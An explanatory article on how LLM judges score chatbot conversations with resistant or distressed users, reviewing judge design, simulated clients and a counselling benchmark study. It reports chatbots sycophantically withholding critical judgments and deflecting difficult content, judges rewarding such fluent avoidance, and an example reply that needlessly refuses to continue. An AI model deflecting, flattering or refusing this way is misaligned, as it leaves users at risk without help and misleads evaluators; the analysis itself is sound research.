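# Why LLM judges can reward fluent avoidance over real handling of difficult users

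## What is an LLM judge, and how does it score a conversation?

An LLM judge is a language model instructed to score or compare a chatbot's replies. A large language model (LLM), the kind of program that runs a chatbot, is trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. It can therefore grade a conversation when a researcher pastes one in, describes what a good reply looks like, and asks for a score. Companies and academics now grade conversations this way in fields from customer service to mental-health support, mostly because human graders are slow and expensive.

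Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) named the practice and first tested it systematically in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare chatbots' answers to the 80 two-turn questions of MT-Bench. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human rater 85% of the time, and two human raters agreed with each other 81% of the time. The questions covered subjects such as writing, mathematics and coding, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the paper largely neglects safety.

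The use of LLM judges then spread quickly. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) reviewed 3,334 conference papers on text generation. They found LLM judges in fewer than 1% of papers from before 2023 and in 46% of those from 2025, compared with 43% for human evaluation that year. Only 254 of the 679 papers that used an LLM judge compared its verdicts with human ones. In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) counted 7 health care studies with LLM judges in 2024, 81 in 2025 and 46 in the first two months of 2026. Eighteen of those 134 studies concern mental and behavioural health.

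### What goes in and what comes out

A judge's prompt contains the conversation, a rubric (the written criteria and scale that a judge or human rater applies), and instructions for formatting the answer. Some prompts also include a reference answer for comparison. The judge generates text as it would for any other prompt, and a script extracts the verdict, which may be a score, a preference for one reply over another, or a label such as "unsafe". Most designs also have the judge write a reason for its verdict.

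In the simplest format, the judge scores a single reply, say from 1 to 10. In the main alternative, it sees two replies to the same message and picks the better one. Zheng and colleagues describe the trade-off. Comparisons pick up small differences, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of chatbots. Ten chatbots make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. Direct scoring needs fewer judgments when there are many chatbots, but it can miss the difference between two similar replies, and the scores tend to shift when the judge model changes.

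A checklist breaks the verdict into parts. *AutoChecklist* (2026), a software toolkit, defines one as a set of yes/no questions about a text, which a judge can answer all at once or one per call. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, give a common formula for turning the answers into one number:

$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k z_k}{\sum_k \max(w_k, 0)}$$

Here $z_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that the reply meets criterion $k$ and 0 if not, and $w_k$ is the criterion's weight. A negative weight makes the criterion a penalty. Suppose a rubric for replies to a despairing user has two criteria: "asks about the user's safety", with weight 3, and "has a warm tone", with weight 1. A warm reply that doesn't ask about safety scores 1/4. It would score 1/2 if the weights were equal, and 1 if the rubric left out the safety criterion.

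Checklists make LLM judges agree more. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test built on unsolved biomedical questions, different judges' scores correlated at only 0.35 when they rated loosely defined qualities, but at 0.82 when they used a fixed checklist for each question. The judges' scoring has yet to be compared with that of human experts, so these results don't show whether the scores are correct.

There is no agreed standard for any of these choices. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, ran ten models through 60 judge designs, each of which marked 600 answers as correct or incorrect with the true answer in view. Average accuracy was 96.5%. But judges with similar accuracy erred in different directions, and changing the model shifted the share of errors in which a wrong answer was marked correct by up to 56.1 percentage points. Marking against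 a known answer is also about the easiest task a judge can have, and a conversation with a distressed person has no such answer.

### Single turns and whole transcripts

A judge can score one reply at a time or a whole transcript, and some faults can't be seen in a single turn. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026), a test of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide, gives two reasons for scoring the whole conversation. Users may mention suicidal thoughts only in passing and after many turns, and a reply that is harmless once can become harmful when the chatbot keeps repeating it without addressing the risk.

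When Zheng and colleagues split a two-turn conversation across two prompts, GPT-4 sometimes misidentified the earlier answer it was supposed to grade. Showing both turns in one prompt greatly reduced the problem. Later designs also try to capture detail about individual turns. In *RankJudge* (2026), the judge reads two full conversations, picks the better one, and identifies the round with the worst reply in the other and the type of flaw. The judge in *Enjoy Your Talk* (2026) scores every turn and also decides whether the user achieved their goal.

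Reading the whole conversation does not help a judge score a fault correctly if its rubric has no category for that fault. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examines a chatbot that takes food and drink orders, with a built-in judge that scored understanding of the customer's intent, brand voice and personalisation. Human reviewers confirmed 30 recurring faults, and the rubric had no category for half of them, such as losing track of the cart or mishandling a confirmation. The judge often noticed these faults anyway. In 220 test conversations, it wrote 114 free-text notes describing a confirmation or cart problem, but filed 113 of them under "brand voice". These notes are better evidence about judges than the paper's headline finding, that the system's quality gate flagged none of 100 conversations in which people found 23 defects, because the company had never connected the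 gate to the judge's scores. The notes come from a single product, but the same thing could happen wherever a rubric includes tone and omits the handling of trouble.

### Why researchers use judges, and for what

One reason to use LLM judges is that they are fast and cheap. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025) had LLM judges grade machine-written summaries of patient records with a rubric that clinicians had already used. A clinician took about ten minutes per summary, while the best judge took 22 seconds and cost about five cents. An LLM judge's grading is also easier to repeat than a human panel's, because a researcher can run the same prompt on the same transcripts again, although the verdicts may differ. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) cites tests in which judges gave the same verdict more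 than 95% of the time with the model's randomness setting at zero, but as little as 70% of the time at a higher setting.

Most LLM judges are used in benchmarks, which are standard tests that help researchers rank chatbots or help a company choose between two. Others monitor products already in use. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed teams that run AI agents and found that 52% used an LLM judge and 74% relied on people to check the output. Many did both.

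LLM judges also supply rewards for training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several replies to a prompt, each reply receives a reward, and training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. *Thomson* (2026), a report on the training of one such model, describes using automatic checks where a program can verify the outcome and LLM judges for open-ended qualities. Conversation mostly needs the judges. Their errors in training can change how a model behaves as well as where it ranks, because a model rewarded for a certain kind of reply will produce more of it.

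A more accurate judge does not always train a better model. Zhang and colleagues trained small models on medical and scientific questions, using rewards from judges that gave either true/false verdicts or ratings from 0 to 10. The ratings led to higher test scores in 10 of 16 comparisons, although they were not consistently more accurate than the verdicts. This is probably because true/false verdicts often gave several replies the same reward, so training could not favor one over another. Other language models supplied both the verdicts treated as correct and the final test scores, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have preferred the resulting models.

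### Simulated users

Many chatbot tests use a simulated user, a language model that plays the user or client. The chatbot under test replies to it, and a third model judges the conversation. Replaying the user's half of an old conversation instead works badly. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) points out that a scripted "yes" or "that one" stops making sense as soon as the chatbot asks a different question. Human role-players are slow and inconsistent, and asking people to act out a suicidal crisis raises ethical problems.

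In VERA-MH, for example, Belli and colleagues worked with clinicians to write 100 personas, 30 each at high, medium and low risk of suicide and 10 at no risk as a control group. They recommend two conversations per persona, of up to 30 turns each. The judge receives a full transcript and answers up to 35 questions one at a time, nearly all of them yes/no. The questions cover five areas, including whether the chatbot noticed signs of risk, followed up with clarifying questions and guided the user to human help. Within each area, the question about the most serious fault comes first. A "yes" means the chatbot committed the fault, which settles the rating for that area. The chatbot earns the top rating only if the judge goes through every question without finding a fault.

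The weak point is how realistically the simulated users behave. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on a customer-service benchmark that normally uses simulated users. The simulators were too cooperative. They gave complete information at the start, showed little realistic frustration, and changed course without objecting after a chatbot's mistake, where people pushed back. The chatbot succeeded more often with simulators than with people, and the simulators' feedback on it was more positive. The human participants were also playing customers from a script, so the gap between simulators and truly angry customers may be even larger.

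Simulated patients have similar trouble. The first simulated users in VERA-MH thanked the chatbot profusely, and VERA-MH's developers had to rewrite the instructions for those users. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians reviewed simulated conversations and found that the users usually conveyed the intended level of risk. How openly they spoke about it matched the instructions exactly in only a minority of cases, though most mismatches were off by a single category. If a simulated user gives in too easily in a test of how chatbots handle difficult people, the chatbot has less difficult behavior to avoid and the judge has less avoidance to detect.

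### Reliability, validity and the human yardstick

A score is reliable if repeating the measurement gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is said to measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) takes both ideas from the social sciences and links unreliable scores to random error and invalid scores to systematic error, which pushes every score the same way. Repeating a test exposes random error but not systematic error, which is the same each time.

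Norman and colleagues found that a judge can be consistent and still biased. They showed judges pairs of answers in both orders, so an unbiased judge should pick the first answer half the time. Qwen 3 8B was off by 19 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 12.5, yet both scored above 0.95 out of 1 for consistency with their own earlier verdicts. Position bias is easier to detect than bias towards length, a certain style or the judge's own writing, because anyone can test for it by swapping the order of the answers.

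To test a judge's validity, researchers nearly always compare its scores with human ratings. For sensitive conversations, the natural choice is an expert rating, a score from someone trained in the subject, such as a licensed clinician. But human ratings are imperfect. Chehbouni and colleagues point to vague instructions and shifting definitions in past human evaluations, so when a judge matches human ratings, it is unclear what those ratings measured. People also agree more on some questions than on others. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study, raters agreed closely on whether a sentence was positive or negative but less closely on whether it was toxic, and the judges' scores were also further from the human average on toxicity.

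Researchers measure how closely two raters match with an agreement coefficient, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Raw percentages overstate agreement because they include matches that happen by chance. Two raters who each pass nine replies in ten at random will agree 82% of the time. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a judge that sorted answers to surgical patients' questions into four categories matched physicians in 93.1% of cases, a coefficient of 0.85. Norman and colleagues put the coefficient at about 0.48 for a judge with 85% agreement on MT-Bench. Belli and colleagues report at least 0.77 between LLM judges and clinicians on simulated conversations about suicide risk, the same level that the clinicians reached with one another. Judges can evidently do well on sensitive material, at least when a narrow rubric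 spells out the faults.

Many rubrics are looser than that, and many users are harder to deal with than those in MT-Bench. They resist advice, turn hostile, hint at self-harm, insist on a delusion or pressure the chatbot to give in. A reply can address the difficulty, gently or directly, or avoid it even when the situation calls for addressing it. An evasive reply can still be courteous, well formed and pleasant to read. LLM judges may score such replies highly because they are fluent, and may do so consistently enough that repeating the test would never reveal the problem.

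## How does avoidance differ from tactful handling?

Avoidance means leaving difficult content untouched when the situation calls for dealing with it. Tone alone doesn't show whether a reply is avoidant. Counsellors have good reasons not to argue with a client who resists, and a skilful reply often looks mild, so a judge that prefers non-confrontational replies isn't necessarily making a mistake. Telling an angry client to calm down is blunt, but it still avoids whatever made the client angry.

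### What counts as resistance

Clinicians usually discuss difficult clients under the heading of resistance. In one common definition, a resistant client avoids or limits the self-disclosure a counsellor asks for because it causes discomfort or anxiety. *Beyond Compliance* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) credits this definition to a 1989 paper by Otani, though *Addressing Client Resistance* (Watson) quotes it from a 1979 book by Pope. Otani also sorted 22 forms of resistance into four groups, and *The Nature of Resistance* (Kottler, 1992) gives examples of them. Clients may withhold communication by staying silent, restrict it to small talk or abstractions, respond manipulatively, for example by discounting what the counsellor offers, or break the rules of counselling by missing appointments.

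The definition fits a silent client better than a hostile one, who may be disclosing a lot. *RECAP* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers both with 13 types of resistance in text-based counselling. These include "discounting", which means attacking the counsellor's competence or the process, and "limit setting", which means asking not to discuss something. Trained annotators sorted 23,930 client messages from a Chinese counselling platform into the 13 types or "collaboration", with an agreement coefficient of 0.72. Li and colleagues then applied a model trained on those labels to other sessions. More resistance was associated with a weaker relationship between client and counsellor, and the association was particularly strong for discounting.

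### Why counsellors try not to argue

Much of the evidence against arguing comes from motivational interviewing, a counselling style that draws out the client's own reasons to change. In *Enhancing motivation for change in problem drinking* (1993), researchers randomly assigned 42 problem drinkers to confrontational counselling, client-centred counselling or a waiting list. The confrontational style produced significantly more resistance, and more resistance predicted worse outcomes a year later. Clients whose counsellors confronted them more were also drinking more by then (r = 0.65, where 1 is a perfect correlation). But the two styles did not differ in their overall effect on drinking. The random assignment makes the first result fairly good evidence that confrontation causes resistance. The link between confrontation and later drinking is weaker evidence of causation, since counsellors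 may have confronted the heaviest drinkers most.

*Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing* describes an earlier study in which three supervisors ranked nine counsellors by empathy. The rankings predicted clients' drinking six months later (r = 0.82), though nine counsellors are too few to estimate the correlation precisely.

*Difficult Clients* (Seligman and Gaaserud, 1994) describes a 1985 study by Patterson and Forgatch in which clients became less compliant when therapists taught or confronted them. Support was less likely to provoke resistance. Patterson and Forgatch still considered teaching and confrontation necessary parts of therapy, so a client's annoyance doesn't prove that a reply was wrong.

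Confrontation can be harsh or gentle. *Confrontation in Addiction Treatment* (2007) quotes a newspaper account of a company's medical director telling an executive, in front of colleagues, to "shut up and listen" when the executive denied having a drinking problem. Seligman and Gaaserud find that most writing on difficult clients supports some confrontation, and pass on guidelines for keeping it gentle and specific. A judge that penalised every challenge to the user would mark down replies that many counsellors would defend.

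### Repairing a strained relationship

In therapy, a "rupture" is a strain in the bond between therapist and client or a breakdown in their cooperation. Babl, Gómez Penedo and colleagues (2026), in *Alliance Ruptures and Psychotherapy Outcomes*, pooled four studies with 301 clients and found that ruptures were associated with worse outcomes (r = −0.21). Either person can cause a rupture by moving against the other, which is called confrontation, or by moving away from the other or from the work of therapy, which is called withdrawal. An avoidant reply is a small withdrawal, so a therapist who gives one can contribute to a rupture.

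There is more evidence on repair. *Repairing Alliance Ruptures* (2019) covers 11 studies with 1,314 patients. Patients whose ruptures were repaired did better than those whose ruptures were not (r = 0.29, 95% CI 0.10 to 0.47; d = 0.62). Across six studies, however, training therapists in repair had no statistically significant effect on patients (r = 0.11). Patients' improvement may therefore explain some of the link, because ruptures are probably easier to repair with patients who are already improving.

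Advice on what to say rests mainly on expert opinion. Eubanks, Burckell and Goldfried (2018), in *Clinical Consensus Strategies to Repair Ruptures in the Therapeutic Alliance*, asked 134 peer-nominated experts to rate ways of responding. The experts agreed on validating the client's experience and exploring the rupture in the same session, but generally thought that work on changing the client's patterns of behaviour should wait for a later session. Boswell, Constantino and colleagues (2024), in *Responding to Key Process Markers as a Focus of Psychotherapy Training*, add that the therapist should take at least partial responsibility, but acknowledge that precise evidence for particular strategies is lacking.

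### Asking about suicide

Avoiding the subject of suicide with a user who may be suicidal can be dangerous, even though it can look tactful. People often don't mention suicidal thoughts on their own, as *Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses* points out, so someone has to ask about them.

Studies don't support the common fear that asking someone about suicide will put the idea in their head. *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality*, a meta-analysis of 13 articles, found no significant harm and supports screening everyone. *What's the harm in asking* found no significant effect on suicidal behaviour, self-harm or distress. Its strongest evidence comes from eight randomised trials, and it calls for more to settle the question. *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide* (Blades, Stritzke and colleagues, 2018) found that taking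 part was often beneficial, more so for adolescents than for adults, according to The Mental Elf, a site that summarises mental health research.

*Predicting short-term suicide risk* recommends exploring suicidal thoughts gradually and warmly, and advises against a yes/no interrogation. A reply to a user at risk can ask about these thoughts very gently, but it is avoidance if it doesn't ask at all.

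### Five replies to one complaint

Suppose a client writes, "You're just reading from a script. This is pointless." *RECAP* calls this behaviour discounting. The client is complaining that the replies feel canned and that the counselling isn't helping.

| Type of reply | Wording | What it does with the complaints | Could a clinician defend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm and avoidant | "Thank you for being so open. I'm really glad you're here. What else has been on your mind this week?" | Praises the client and changes the subject | No |
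| Lecturing | "Counselling is structured because structure works. People who stick with it usually see results." | Disputes both and asks nothing | Hardly, unless the client had asked how counselling works |
| Confrontational | "You call it pointless, but you haven't tried anything I've suggested." | Takes up the second and blames the client | Not in this form |
| Gentle and engaged | "It sounds as if my answers have felt canned, and I may have missed what you needed. Where did I lose you?" | Accepts that the first may be fair and asks about it | Yes |
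| Refusing | "I can't continue this conversation. Please contact a mental health professional." | Ends the conversation without addressing either | No, since nothing in the message calls for ending it |

The gentle reply invites the client to discuss the problem, validates the complaint and takes some responsibility, as Boswell and colleagues recommend. It is no more confrontational than the warm reply. Under a rubric that covered only warmth and politeness, the two would score about the same, and the warm reply might score higher. The lecture and the confrontation handle the complaint badly, but they don't avoid it. If the counsellor is a chatbot, the client may well be right about the script, which is another advantage of the gentle reply.

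Trained raters can agree on differences of this kind. In *Multi-dimensional Assessment and Explainable Feedback for Counselor Responses to Client Resistance*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had raters judge whether each of four qualities was absent, weak or strong in 3,836 replies from counsellors to resistant clients. The qualities were respect for autonomy, alignment with the client's stance, emotional resonance and conversational orientation. Agreement coefficients were between 0.74 and 0.77, but the paper describes the raters as psychology students in one place and as experienced licensed counsellors in another.

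Conversational orientation, which means giving the client a way to explore further, is the quality closest to engagement. A reply that only says "It's true" counts as weak. Licensed counsellors wrote all the replies, but the raters found this quality absent in 41% of them and strong in only 12%, so a human reply isn't necessarily a good standard. Conversational orientation was also the hardest quality for general-purpose models to rate. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, chose the same level as the raters only about 45% of the time.

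### How chatbots deflect

Avoidance is also common outside counselling. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 200 Reddit posts about personal conflicts and 400 posts stating unpopular opinions. Each model first evaluated each post as a stranger's, then replied as if the user had written it. When replying directly, the models withheld between 28% and 46% of the critical judgments they had made about the same person's actions. Telling the models that the user had been feeling lonely raised the rate by an average of 12.9 percentage points.

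On matters of opinion, the models almost never went from disagreeing to agreeing. They softened their disagreement or took no position, and the latter became more common when they knew that the user felt bad. The share of GPT-4o's disagreements that turned non-committal rose by 57.9 percentage points for distressed users. This is a large increase, but GPT-4o had initially disagreed with only about 38 of the posts.

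Li and colleagues read the non-committal replies to opinions and identified four patterns. In "selective engagement", which appeared in every model, the reply addresses only the least disputed part of the post. One user accused political groups of hypocrisy and cited hostile comments online, and models answered that online discussions can become heated. "Rephrasing", most common in Gemini, restates the opinion and adds that the issue is complex. "Display of concern", most consistent in DeepSeek, validates the user's presumed feelings without addressing the opinion. GPT-5 also asked "topic-shifting questions", open questions that lead away from what the user said. The paper gives no counts for these patterns.

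The non-committal replies also scored highest on an automatic measure of emotional warmth. But the emotions they expressed were the worst match for those in the user's post, which suggests the warmth was generic.

A reply that takes no side is avoidant only if the user needed an answer, so some of the non-committal replies may have been appropriate. The opinion posts didn't include a request for the model's view, and a company may want its chatbot to stay neutral on politics.

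### When stepping back is right

Sometimes a good reply leaves the difficult content alone. A client who asks to talk about something else today is setting a limit, and the counsellor can respect it by saying, "We can leave that for now, and come back to it if you ever want to." Changing the subject without acknowledging the request would look similar on a checklist of topics, but the client couldn't tell whether the counsellor had heard. A counsellor who respects a limit can still return to the subject later. Watson lists gentle persistence among the recommended strategies for clients who are unwilling to go on.

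Seligman and Gaaserud report advice for clients whom a court or hospital has sent to counselling. The advice includes minimising demands, helping the client save face and even ignoring resistance, because pressing such clients can turn into a struggle for control. Zilcha-Mano and Muran (2024), in *Thinking Transtheoretically About Alliance and Rupture*, propose a framework in which some patients receive no repair work, though the framework still needs testing.

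With an abusive user, the assistant may first need to calm the exchange. A reply such as "I want to help with the refund, and I can do that if the insults stop" addresses the abuse by setting a boundary and keeps the original problem open. The assistant could explore why the user is angry later, or not at all. The main exception to stepping back from a subject is when someone may be in danger. If a user hints at suicide and then asks to change the subject, the reply should still ask about their safety.

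### A test that two raters could apply

These cases suggest a test with three steps. Each rater works alone.

1. Before reading the reply, write down the main difficult thing in the user's message in one sentence. If there is nothing difficult, stop.
2. Decide whether the reply needed to deal with it now. Assume that it did, unless the user asked to leave the matter, was too heated to discuss it or had already received an answer. If there are signs of danger, the answer is always yes.
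3. Underline any words in the reply that deal with it. Words count if they answer the point, ask about it, accept or dispute it, or act on it. Thanking the user, repeating the point or offering sympathy that would suit any complaint doesn't count. For suicide risk, only a question about safety or a step towards help counts.

A reply is avoidant if it needed to address the difficulty and the rater has underlined nothing in it. By this test, the warm reply and the refusal in the table avoid the client's complaints, and the other three don't. Since the lecture and the confrontation pass, raters need a separate score for how well a reply handles what it addresses. Writing down the main point before reading the reply guards against selective engagement, because a rater who reads the reply first may assume that whatever it addresses is the main point.

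The third step's strict rule on repetition will sometimes fail a counsellor who reflects a client's words back to encourage them to say more. With a full transcript, raters can check whether the counsellor returns to the point in the next turn or two. They shouldn't allow that delay when there are signs of danger.

Nobody has measured how well raters agree on this test. The closest evidence is for the third step. Li, Menon and colleagues had three annotators sort 70 replies to opinions into four stances, one of which covered replies that only validated feelings or otherwise sidestepped the opinion. The annotators' agreement coefficient was 0.82, and GPT-4.1, given the same instructions, reached 0.76 against their majority verdict. The second step takes more clinical judgment and will probably produce more disagreement, so raters should record their answers to the two steps separately.

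## Do judges overrate counsellor models that sidestep a resistant client?

*When Clients Stop Following* (Qin, Zhao and colleagues, June 2026) makes the most direct claim that LLM judges reward avoidance. In the study, 19 models counselled simulated clients who resist, and an LLM judge scored the conversations. General-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 scored far higher than most models trained for counselling. Qin and colleagues concluded that LLM judging "favors fluency and avoidance over genuine resistance management".

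The judge may well have overrated general-purpose models against at least one counselling model. But the study doesn't establish that the general-purpose models avoided clients' resistance, or that the judge rewarded them for doing so.

### Simulated clients who give in

Simulated clients can be as over-cooperative as the simulated customers Zhou and colleagues tested. Many object for a few turns and then go along with whatever the counsellor suggests, a pattern Qin and colleagues call "counselor-following".

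Liu and colleagues measured this compliance in April 2026. They paired four client simulators with the same counsellor model, SoulChat2.0, and counted the client's cooperative replies. For PATIENT-Ψ, which role-plays a written profile, 87.94% of replies were cooperative. The share was 78.62% for AnnaAgent, which adds a random emotion at each turn, 62.33% for a third simulator, whose clients are not very receptive to advice, and 60.84% for the team's own simulator, ResistClient.

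ResistClient is a small language model trained on counselling sessions that DeepSeek-V3.2 had partly rewritten. The rewritten client resists when a counsellor's remark could plausibly provoke that client. ResistClient also generates a motive before each reply, and a second round of training rewarded motives and replies that four counsellors had rated highly. Counsellors scored its realism at 2.39 out of 3, against 1.87 for PATIENT-Ψ. Liu and colleagues give no cooperation rate for real clients, so the simulators' cooperation rates show which are harder to counsel but not which is most realistic.

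### How CARS decides when to resist

Qin and colleagues built their own resistant client, CARS, on DeepSeek-v3.2. It draws on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which helps people examine the thoughts behind their distress. CBT therapists sometimes draw a diagram of how a client's core beliefs lead to assumptions, then to automatic thoughts, and finally to feelings and behaviour. Each CARS client has one such diagram for life in general and another for the counselling session. Before each reply, CARS goes through five steps:

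1. It identifies the topic of the counsellor's message.
2. It checks whether the topic touches a belief in the session diagram.
3. If so, it decides whether the counsellor's approach confirms the client's negative expectation.
4. It updates an emotion score from 0 to 100 and sets a goal, such as cooperating or defending.
5. It writes a reply of at most two sentences.

Suppose a client expects homework to expose them as lazy. If the counsellor scolds them for not doing it, that confirms the expectation, and the client will probably resist. If the counsellor explains what the homework is for, the belief no longer determines how the client replies. When nothing triggers a belief, the client goes along with the counsellor.

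Four CBT experts found the resistance fairly plausible. When DeepSeek-v3.2 played the client, they gave it 3.87 out of 5 for showing the intended kind of resistance and 3.96 for showing it at the right time and strength.

### What the judge scored

Each of the 19 models counselled the same 30 client profiles. Four were general-purpose models, 11 were counselling models from other groups, and four were versions of STREAMS, the team's own system. For comparison, the models also counselled cooperative clients based on PATIENT-Ψ.

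STREAMS divides the counsellor's job between two models. A "Thinker" picks one of 15 strategies, such as encouragement or confrontation, and a "Presenter" writes the reply. The Presenter is a small trained model in STREAMS-SFT and STREAMS-RL, and GPT-5.4 in STREAMS-SG and STREAMS-RG. All four Thinkers learned from example conversations, and those in STREAMS-RL and STREAMS-RG were also trained with reinforcement learning.

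The scores come from a benchmark in *PsychEval* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which turns clinical questionnaires into prompts for an LLM judge. Qin and colleagues used ten of its scores, five about the client and five about the counsellor, with DeepSeek-v3.2 as the judge. Their argument relies most on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS), which covers CBT skills such as setting an agenda, helping clients question their own thoughts and assigning homework. The scores are apparently out of 10.

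With resistant clients, GPT-5.4 scored 9.33 on the CTRS and SoulChat2 (which Liu and colleagues call SoulChat2.0) scored 5.39. All four general-purpose models scored higher with resistant clients than with cooperative ones, while 10 of the 11 outside counselling models scored lower. DeepSeek-v3.2 and SoulChat2 scored almost the same with cooperative clients (7.13 and 7.06), but DeepSeek-v3.2 scored much higher with resistant ones (8.33 compared with 5.39).

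It is odd for a counsellor to look better with a harder client. The judge may have missed something that general-purpose models did badly, as Qin and colleagues believe, or resistance may have given capable models more chance to show skill. We can't tell from the scores alone which explanation is right.

PsychEval wasn't designed with resistance in mind, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that highly resistant clients are underrepresented in the case reports it is based on. One of its five counsellor scores comes from a 65-item scale they wrote themselves. Several items reward natural flow, gentle and caring language, or a steady tone. One covers whether the counsellor encouraged the client to voice doubts, but none covers whether the counsellor dealt with a client's objection to the counselling. A careful human rater using this scale could also give high marks to a smooth but evasive counsellor.

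### The evidence for avoidance

Qin and colleagues found that, with resistant clients, general-purpose models shifted towards psychoeducation (explaining how symptoms or therapy work) and towards asking about the client's thoughts and feelings. They call these strategies safe and non-confrontational, and conclude that the models were avoiding the resistance. They also report that clients of general-purpose models cooperated in over 70% of turns, while counselling models provoked more argument and denial.

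Two measures support the argument. One is resistance triggering frequency (RTF), the share of client turns that show explicit resistance.

The second measure is entropy-weighted time-step mutual information (EWTS-MI). It captures how closely a counsellor's replies depend on what the client has just said, and gives more weight to surprising client turns. For a conversation of $T$ turns, with $x_t$ for the client's turn and $y_{t+1}$ for the counsellor's reply:

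$$I_{\text{EWTS}} = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} w_t \, \text{pmi}(x_t; y_{t+1})}{\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} w_t}, \qquad w_t = -\log_2 P(x_t)$$

Pointwise mutual information (pmi) compares how often two things occur together with how often they would by chance:

$$\text{pmi}(x_t; y_{t+1}) = \log_2 \frac{P(x_t, y_{t+1})}{P(x_t)\,P(y_{t+1})}$$

The pmi is zero if the reply would have been just as likely after any other client turn, and positive if this turn made it more likely. The weight $w_t$ grows as the client's turn becomes less predictable. A turn with probability 1/2 has weight 1, and one with probability 1/16 has weight 4. If the pmi is 0.2 for the first turn and 1.2 for the second, the weighted average is 1.0, while a plain average would be 0.7.

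The weighting exists because cooperative clients are predictable, and a counsellor's response to an unexpected objection reveals more than a response to another "yes". But EWTS-MI measures only whether replies depend on the client's words, and a dependent reply can still be evasive. A counsellor who always answered objections with the same change of subject, and used it nowhere else, could score well. The estimates can also be unstable in short conversations, as Qin and colleagues acknowledge.

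The table shows results for the general-purpose models, the six models that experts later rated, and MeChat, another counselling model. The cooperative scores come from adding the reported differences to the resistant scores.

| Model | CTRS, resistant clients | CTRS, cooperative clients | RTF, resistant clients | EWTS-MI, resistant clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 9.33 | 8.52 | 0.26 | 1.15 |
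| Gemini-3.1 | 8.60 | 7.62 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 8.33 | 7.13 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 7.86 | 7.44 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| STREAMS-RG | 8.94 | 9.75 | 0.19 | 0.64 |
| STREAMS-SG | 8.69 | 9.14 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| STREAMS-RL | 7.87 | 9.28 | 0.23 | 0.79 |
| STREAMS-SFT | 7.37 | 9.39 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Graph2Counsel | 5.83 | 5.92 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| SoulChat2 | 5.39 | 7.06 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| MeChat | 1.94 | 3.22 | 0.67 | 0.42 |

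### Do these measures show avoidance?

GPT-5.4 had the highest EWTS-MI of the 19 models, so by the study's measure it responded most closely to unexpected client behaviour. Qin and colleagues discount this result because GPT-5.4 had a low RTF, and argue that it used its responsiveness to defuse resistance without working through it. Yet they call GPT-5.4's RTF of 0.26 "low" and STREAMS-RL's lower RTF of 0.23 "moderate". If little resistance were a sign of avoidance, every STREAMS version except STREAMS-SFT would be more avoidant than GPT-5.4.

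The RTF figures also don't fit the claim that clients of general-purpose models cooperated in over 70% of turns. The claim could hold for GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.1, but DeepSeek-v3.2's clients resisted in 43% of turns and MiniMax-M2.5's in 52%, so they cooperated in at most 57% and 48%.

The models' choice of strategies isn't clear evidence of avoidance either. The study's list recommends psychoeducation when a client resists taking part in therapy, and clarification, which general-purpose models used more with resistant clients, when a client thinks the counsellor is insincere. Qin and colleagues treat questions about thoughts and feelings as a safe choice when general-purpose models use them, but as a strength when STREAMS relies on them. Readers can't tell from a label like "psychoeducation" whether the explanation answered the client's objection or changed the subject. A lack of confrontation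 isn't a fault in itself, given the evidence that confrontation provokes resistance.

Part of the pattern may come from CARS, the client simulator. Its instructions list educating and explaining among the ways a counsellor can contradict a client's negative expectation. Once that happens, CARS is supposed to stop reasoning from the belief that led to resistance, so a counsellor who explains things should meet less resistance. A low RTF can mean that a counsellor never touched on a sensitive belief or that it handled one well.

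The judge's scores for clients give another reason to doubt that GPT-5.4 steered its clients away from painful subjects. Qin and colleagues attribute an apparent improvement in clients' mood to reduced exposure to negative content, so if GPT-5.4 had avoided those subjects, its conversations should have shown fewer signs of depression. But the judge rated GPT-5.4's clients as the most depressed of the 19 groups and gave them the lowest score for mood.

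In one example, the two systems counsel the same client, a researcher stuck on the conclusion of a paper. The client tells GPT-5.4 that "good" is hard to define and feels like a moving target. GPT-5.4 picks up the image and explains why such a standard hurts. This client resisted in only 7.14% of turns. STREAMS-RL asks how much a thought has been affecting the client's work, and the client objects that numbers are a reminder of the lab's output metrics. STREAMS-RL drops the question and asks what has been happening lately, and the client describes watching a colleague publish another paper.

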